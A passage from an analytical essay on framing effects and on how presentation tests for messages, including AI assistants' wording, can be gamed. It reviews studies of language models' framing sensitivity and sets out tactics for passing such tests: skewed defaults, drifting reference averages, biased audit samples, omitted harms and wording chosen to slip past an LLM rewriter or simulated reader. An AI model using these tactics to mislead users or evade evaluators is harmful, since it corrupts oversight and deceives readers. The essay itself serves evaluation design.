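0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 22% after "missed"

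If the reader knows that a coin picked the word, the answer is 50% either way.

In a typical framing experiment, researchers assign the wording at random but don't tell participants. Participants respond as they would to someone who had chosen the words, so the result combines the effect of their inferences with any effect of the words themselves. Inferences that would be sensible in ordinary life are groundless in the experiment. The students who read "missed 60%" learned nothing about typical players, because the choice of wording was random.

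An evaluator could separate these effects by telling half of the readers that the wording was chosen at random. Any effect that remained among those readers would be hard to defend as good reasoning. No such experiment seems to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from Leong (2018), who put speakers and listeners in competition. Speakers then stopped choosing frames according to reference points, and listeners stopped drawing different inferences from the frames. People can apparently adjust to an untrustworthy speaker, but it is less certain that they would adjust to a random choice, because these inferences are probably largely unconscious.

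A fixed rule can also remove the signal, as long as readers know the rule and the wording depends only on things they can already see. Readers learn nothing from the order if a health assistant always gives the survival rate first, or always gives the larger of two stated figures first. But if its rule is to mention survival when the rate is better than average and deaths when it is worse, readers can infer from the wording how the treatment compares with others.

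### What an AI system's wording can signal

Users rarely know how an AI assistant chooses its words. If it learned the habits of human speakers from its training text, "missed 60%" may carry much the same information from an assistant as from a coach. But the assistant may also be echoing the user's question, following an instruction from the company that runs it, or using a style that earned high ratings in training. The wording would then reveal little or nothing about how the player compares with others.

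Personalization makes the signal even harder to interpret. An assistant might lead with "halves the risk" because slogans work on people like this reader. An ideal reader who knew this would learn something about the assistant's opinion of them but nothing about the drug. An actual reader may respond as though a knowledgeable doctor had chosen the most important fact.

An evaluator could test whether the assistant's wording signals the average by giving it many cases with the same figure but different averages. If the assistant says "missed 60%" more often when the average player makes most of his shots, its wording carries information about the average. If it says "missed" equally often whatever the average is, readers who infer a high average from that word are making a mistake.

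### Language models as readers

An assistant is also a reader, because users frame the questions they ask it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 240 decisions about health, finance, careers and law. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The models had to give a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain.

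The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" after the gain wording to "no" after the loss wording.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues wrote conversational versions of 32 scenarios and had three of the models answer each prompt three times. Two of the researchers checked that every paraphrase kept the same facts, numbers and decision. Answers disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons within the same frame and 34.32% of comparisons between opposite frames.

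These checks come close to establishing logical equivalence, but not the stricter standards. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may sound more worried than one who mentions only the chance of success, and it could be reasonable to give a worried user more cautious advice. However, when the researchers told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative, disagreement only fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. If the models had merely been inferring something about the user from the wording, the instruction should probably have reduced disagreement more.

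Stating both probabilities in the prompt worked much better, cutting disagreement to 6.68%. But in the paper's example, this makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the remaining disagreement is just variation between answers to the same prompt. Tversky and Kahneman had pointed out that people would satisfy invariance if they converted every description to a standard form. Such a form guarantees consistency but isn't necessarily neutral. The standard sentence here gives the chance of success first, and even the study's "neutral" prompts mention only the positive outcome.

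Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied wording much more widely. They expressed a user's false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways that differed in grammatical form, source of evidence, certainty and tone, then tested how readily small and medium-sized models accepted it. Across 16 models, the most persuasive wordings included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with children. Expressions of uncertainty and reports of someone else's belief were among the least persuasive.

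Many of these types are not even logically equivalent, although the paper describes their meaning as constant. "The capital of France might be London" makes a weaker claim than "The capital of France is London", so a reader should give it less weight. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is a claim about the brother. Suppositions were also among the most persuasive types, but a model that is told to suppose something and answers accordingly may simply be following the instruction. The variations in tone come closest to changing only the presentation, though they include sarcasm, which normally reverses the meaning.

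### Human judgements of reframed claims

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) is more useful for evidence about people. The paper is mostly about training models to simulate readers who are susceptible to framing, but it includes a test of its dataset, FrameRef, on 120 people. A language model had rewritten factual claims in five styles: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestigious. The participants made 2,400 judgements about the accuracy of 40 claims, which appeared in their original wording or in one of the five styles.

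Framing made a statistically significant difference to judgements of false claims (p = 0.038) but not of true ones (p = 0.23). The researchers didn't report a direct test of whether framing matters more for false claims, so these results don't establish that it does. The result for false claims is also fragile, because it rests on 20 claims and the test treats all 1,200 judgements as independent even though each participant made several.

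The rewritten claims don't all have the same content either. The authoritative versions had to attribute the claim to an unnamed expert or institution, and the consensus versions had to state that most people agree. These additions are partly content, like the appeals to authority that Blumenau and Lauderdale tested. In the paper's examples, the original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, but the emotional version gives only Texas as his birthplace. Someone who knew he was Texan but wasn't sure about Dallas could reasonably accept the emotional version and doubt the original.

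A second language model checked every rewritten claim, but its instructions allowed extra information that supported the style, as long as the claim still answered the same yes-or-no question. An evaluator who relied on that check could easily mistake the effect of adding an expert or omitting a city for an effect of presentation.

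## How a sender or an evaluator can game each design

So far, the sender has mostly written messages without considering how anyone would test them. But a company that knows the test can choose its facts and wording to pass, and an evaluator who wants a particular verdict can choose a comparison that favors it. *Information Design With Large Language Models* is a good place to start because the sender in its economic model controls both what to disclose and how to frame it.

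### A sender with two choices

In the model, the sender will learn which of several possible states of the world is the true one, and wants to influence a receiver who has to act without knowing. The sender commits to two things in advance. The framing c, such as a slogan, gives the receiver a starting belief μ_c. The sender can pick the framing, but personal and social norms determine which belief it produces. The disclosure rule π gives the probability of sending each signal s in each state ω. The receiver knows this rule and updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule:

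μ_c(ω | s) = μ_c(ω) π(s | ω) / [sum over all states ω′ of μ_c(ω′) π(s | ω′)]

The receiver then takes whichever action looks best.

A tiny change in framing can have a large effect on that action. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. After such a recommendation, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.335), or 49.6%, and acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the judge's starting belief from 33% to one-third, the probability becomes exactly 50%, and the model settles ties in the sender's favour. The prosecutor goes from winning no cases to winning about 66% of them. (The paper describes the prosecutor's rule the other way round, but its figures match this version.)

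Jumps like this occur for almost all preferences if the disclosure rule includes a signal that the sender might send in any state. They also make the sender's task harder, because a slight error in predicting the receiver's belief can ruin the plan. Finding the best framing for a fixed disclosure rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large case.

A sender who can also choose the disclosure rule has an easier task. The sender's best result then changes smoothly with the receiver's starting belief, and there is a much faster way to get close to it. The solution is simple if framing can produce any belief and the sender cares only about what the receiver does. The sender can then frame the matter so that the receiver already prefers the action the sender wants, and disclose nothing.

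The researchers tested this on a fictional clothing brand selling outdoor wear to fashion-conscious shoppers. A language model wrote a slogan and a product description, and GPT-5.2 estimated what such a shopper would believe about the clothes after reading them. Discounts served as the signals, since shoppers can learn something about a product from its price, and a solver calculated the best discount policy for the estimated belief. Another model call scored the text for accuracy. The writing model then used the results to write a new version. The starting text came from the real brand Patagonia. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved on its score, and Claude improved on it more.

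When 55 people judged the starting text, their beliefs were very close to GPT-5.2's estimate. But this check wasn't repeated on the improved texts, so the gains are known only for a simulated shopper.

In this experiment, the writing model's prompt mentioned that withholding information can sometimes help, and the accuracy check's prompt stated that "Omitting information is FINE". Claude's best description never mentions that the clothes are waterproof, though that was one of the facts it was given. So framing in this experiment partly meant choosing which facts to include.

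### The threshold as an allowance

A presentation test limits which framings the sender can use. In the drug example, with a threshold of 15, the fixed and set-based tests allow none of the four original renderings stronger than plain percentages, which take readers to 48. But a company that knows the threshold could write a new rendering that takes readers to 60, just below the strictest limit, and pass all three tests.

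Even a small part of this allowance may be enough to change a reader's decision. Suppose the reader takes the drug if their belief is above 50. A rendering that leaves them at 51 leads them to take the drug when they wouldn't have after plain percentages, but its presentation effect is only 3 under the fixed design, −6 under the averaged one and 5 under the set-based one. As with the judge, limiting how far belief moves doesn't limit what people do as a result.

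### Choosing a flattering default

The simplest way to game the fixed design is to change the default. If the company persuades the evaluator to replace plain percentages with the patient's story, perhaps by pointing out that patients say they like stories, the measured effect of "halves the risk" falls from 22 to 6.

A company that can't change the default can choose content that looks good under it. Suppose the drug also lowers a blood marker from 5 units to 3, and every version of the message gives both levels and the 40% fall. Readers end up at 50 if the message leads with the units and at 66 if it leads with the percentage. If the default always leads with percentages, a message about the marker can take readers to 66 with a measured effect of zero, because it matches the default. The company would then have a reason to write about blood markers whenever the percentages look impressive,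 and to put its other results in a footnote.

### Moving the average

"Halves the risk" already passes the averaged test, with an effect of 13. The company can get a stronger message to pass by adding to the stock of renderings that the evaluator averages. Suppose it adds a fifth rendering so alarming that test readers end up at 90. With equal weights, the mean rises from 57 to 63.6 and the effect of "halves the risk" falls to 6.4. Other messages can then take readers as high as 78 and still pass, even if the company never sends the alarming version to anyone.

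A company can also game a reference distribution that the evaluator keeps updating. Suppose the evaluator recalculates the mean from the company's latest messages and allows each new batch to exceed it by 4 points. The mean starts at 57, so the company sends messages that take readers to 61. These become the new reference, and the next batches can take readers to 65 and then 69. The evaluator flags none of these batches because each exceeds the current mean by only 4 points.

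Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed the same tactic against software that flags data far from a running average. The effort an attacker needs grows in proportion to how far they shift the average if the software discards old data, but exponentially if it keeps everything. In the drug example, three complete replacements of the stock raise the mean by 12 points. If the evaluator kept every old message, the company would have to expand the stock to about 20 times its original size to get the same rise.

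Something similar seems to happen in schemes that pay electricity customers to use less at busy times. The operator measures each reduction against a baseline, the customer's own earlier use, so a customer can raise the baseline by using more on ordinary days. *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, by Ellman and Xiao, models this tactic step by step. Chen and Kleit (2016) found in *Money for Nothing* that baselines can be systematically higher than the use they are supposed to represent, especially among experienced participants, and they think manipulation is the likely reason.

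### Biased samples

If the stock of renderings is large, the evaluator may test only a sample. A company that supplies the sample can bias it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such an attack on SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP compares the prediction for one person with the average prediction for a background sample, and divides the difference among the person's features. The background sample has the same role as the reference distribution in the averaged design.

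In the paper's scenario, an auditor sees that a company's model treats two groups differently. The company replies that acceptable features explain the gap, so the auditor uses SHAP to find out how much of it comes from a sensitive feature such as gender. For privacy reasons, the company provides only samples of its data. It draws one group's sample honestly. For the other group, it favours people whose data make the sensitive feature look unimportant, while keeping the distribution of the model's outputs close to the true one. The auditor already has the outputs for everyone and runs two statistical tests for cherry-picking.

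Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200. The median attack cut the apparent importance of the sensitive feature by about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on two others, and the tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. The attack hides only one feature at a time and works only on versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features.

It also differs from an attack on a presentation test. Laberge and colleagues left the total gap between the groups alone and changed how SHAP divided it, whereas the drug company wants to change the average. An evaluator who knew what readers believed after every rendering in the stock would probably notice the manipulation, but wouldn't need a sample. A more realistic evaluator could compare the sample with the stock only on properties such as length and topic, and a company could match those and still choose the most persuasive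 renderings.

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested a closer equivalent, in which a company fakes the audited figure itself. The figure was the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' rates of positive decisions divided by the higher. Regulators often require it to be at least 0.8. The company submitted a tenth or a fifth of its data. In three of seven datasets, it could reach 0.8 and still pass all seven tests of whether the sample was representative, although the true ratio in one of those datasets was 0.35. The other four datasets were harder to fake. In one, the company could raise the ratio from 0.30 to 0.54 by submitting a tenth of the data, but only to 0.42 by submitting a fifth.

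The company may be able to change the results without choosing the sample. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor that does this by dividing a continuous feature into different ranges before the auditor sees the data. A sender could similarly influence how an evaluator sorts renderings into types, for example by presenting three near-copies of a slogan as three different approaches.

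### Trimming or padding the set

Under the set-based design, the company wants to remove the renderings that move readers least. If it persuades the evaluator to exclude frequencies and plain percentages, perhaps by arguing that many people find numbers confusing, only the patient's story and "halves the risk" remain. The smallest shift then rises from 6 points to 24, and the effect of "halves the risk" falls from 24 points to 6.

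A critic of the company can do the opposite. Adding a footnote so dull that readers stay at 40 makes all 30 points count as manipulation. This is a particular danger for honest messages about important facts. A message about the far more effective drug normally has an effect of zero under all three designs, but one such footnote raises its set-based effect to 50. The averaged design is less sensitive, because the mean falls only from 90 to 80 and the message passes with an effect of 10. (The same trick does raise the averaged effect of "halves the risk" from 13 to 16.4, enough to condemn it.)

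An evaluator who sees the results before choosing a design can clear the phrase "halves the risk" without changing any renderings, just by reporting the averaged effect.

### Leaving out a harm

All three designs hold the content constant, so none of them can detect what the content leaves out. Suppose the drug causes liver damage in a few patients, and the four original messages all mention this. The company now deletes it from every version:

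| What the message leads with | Belief when the harm is stated | Belief when the harm is omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 46 | 62 |
| Plain percentages | 48 | 63 |
| Patient's story | 64 | 68 |
| "Halves the risk" | 70 | 70 |

Readers of "halves the risk" end up at 70 either way, perhaps because the slogan had already distracted them from the harm. But by telling readers less, the company has raised the comparison values and made its message look more honest. The slogan's effect falls from 22 to 7 under the fixed design, from 13 to 4.25 under the averaged design and from 24 to 8 under the set-based design.

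The company could even drop the slogan. If it sends plain percentages and leaves out the harm, readers reach 63, compared with 48 when the message mentions the harm, and the fixed effect is zero. Testing only presentation therefore gives a company that can't use slanted wording a reason to slant its choice of facts.

Mentioning a drug's harms only when they are trivial would work less well for the company in the economic model, because the receiver knows the disclosure rule and would take silence as a bad sign. But people who ask an AI assistant about a drug usually don't know what it tends to leave out.

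### Writing for the rewriter

If the evaluator uses a language model to write the neutral version, the company can run the same model and look for slant that it doesn't remove. For example, the company could call its patient programme "Half the Risk". The model would probably keep a proper name, so readers of the neutral version might still end up at 62 instead of 48, and the measured effect would be 8 instead of 22.

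The double rewrite corrects for the rewriter's habit of tidying text, but it misses persuasive wording that the rewriter can't reproduce, such as a patient's unusually moving story. This gives the company a reason to look for such wording.

A company could also target the simulated reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) shows that maximizing the information a particular class of models can use is a workable version of persuasion when the receiver is a machine. To pass a presentation test, a company would instead look for wording that influences people but not the model. It could use the same search loop as the clothing experiment, with a different score. Such wording may not be hard to find, since Pohl and colleagues found almost no relation between how their models ranked persuasive comments and how the people being simulated ranked them.

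The evaluator could keep the rewriter secret or switch between several. Secrecy prevents honest companies from checking their messages before release, and it may not last. Lafargue and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the audited company knows which tests it faces. Testing the original message on real readers is a better safeguard, though it gives up some of the savings from simulation.

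### Fixing the comparison in advance

Most of these tactics require that someone with a stake in the verdict can influence the comparison. An outside party could prevent this by choosing the design, the threshold and the renderings before the company submits any messages. Lafargue and colleagues similarly advise auditors to avoid letting the audited company choose the sample freely and to have access to the full data where possible. They also recommend large samples and several different tests, but acknowledge that careful manipulation can still go undetected.

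The main drawback is that the outside party may choose badly, which penalizes an honest sender. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) addresses a similar problem by having the auditor decide in advance which models a platform could plausibly be using and treat answers that don't fit as a sign of manipulation. The method has to assume that this expectation is correct, because otherwise it would wrongly suspect an honest platform. Suppose the outside party makes frequencies the default for every drug, and a company adds a clear diagram that corrects a common misunderstanding and takes readers from 46 to 62. The diagram fails because its effect is 16.

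Companies can also work out from a published default which content it makes look better. The outside party could reduce this problem by drawing the default at random from a published list after the company has committed to its content. The company then couldn't be sure in advance whether an honest message would pass.

### Freezing the distribution

An evaluator can freeze the reference distribution to stop it from drifting. In the example, the mean would stay at 57 and a batch of messages at 69 would have an effect of 12, three times the allowance. But ordinary language and common practice change, so a frozen distribution gradually stops representing them.

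Freezing can also preserve an earlier manipulation. In 2012, staff at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) alleged that an energy firm had advised a paper company in Maine to inflate its electricity baseline, then keep offering reductions at the minimum price so that the inflated baseline stayed frozen. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England* (2013), FERC found that the paper company had inflated the baseline by cutting back its own generators when this made no economic sense. FERC explained that both firms were paid because the programme measured the company's electricity use against the inflated baseline. An evaluator therefore needs to check the stock of renderings before freezing it, which is difficult if the company being evaluated has been adding to it for years.

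A compromise is to keep updating the distribution but cap each sender's share. If the company's messages can make up at most a tenth of the stock and the rest stay at 57, the mean cannot rise above about 57.4, and the company cannot take readers past about 61.4. Kloft and Laskov prove a similar limit for a capped attacker. The cap gives little protection if the whole industry moves in the same direction, because the other nine-tenths of the stock then rises too.

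### A separate test for omission

To detect omissions, the evaluator needs a fuller version of the content, which can be written c⁺. The evaluator compares the company's message with c⁺ in the default rendering, and splits the difference:

b(c, p) − b(c⁺, p₀) = [b(c, p) − b(c, p₀)] + [b(c, p₀) − b(c⁺, p₀)]

The first bracket is the fixed presentation effect and the second is the effect of the omission. For "halves the risk" without the harm, the total is 70 − 48 = 22, of which 7 points come from presentation and 15 from omission. The effect of the omission has to be measured with the default rendering. If the evaluator instead added the harm to the slogan version, readers would still be at 70, and the omission would appear to have no effect.

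This test needs at least one more group of readers, and someone has to decide what belongs in c⁺. Every message leaves out most facts, so the evaluator can't penalize every omission. A critic could demand that c⁺ include rare and frightening side effects until no honest message passed, while a company could lobby to keep serious ones out. Companies might also list every conceivable harm, which would satisfy the omission test but make readers less likely to notice the liver damage.
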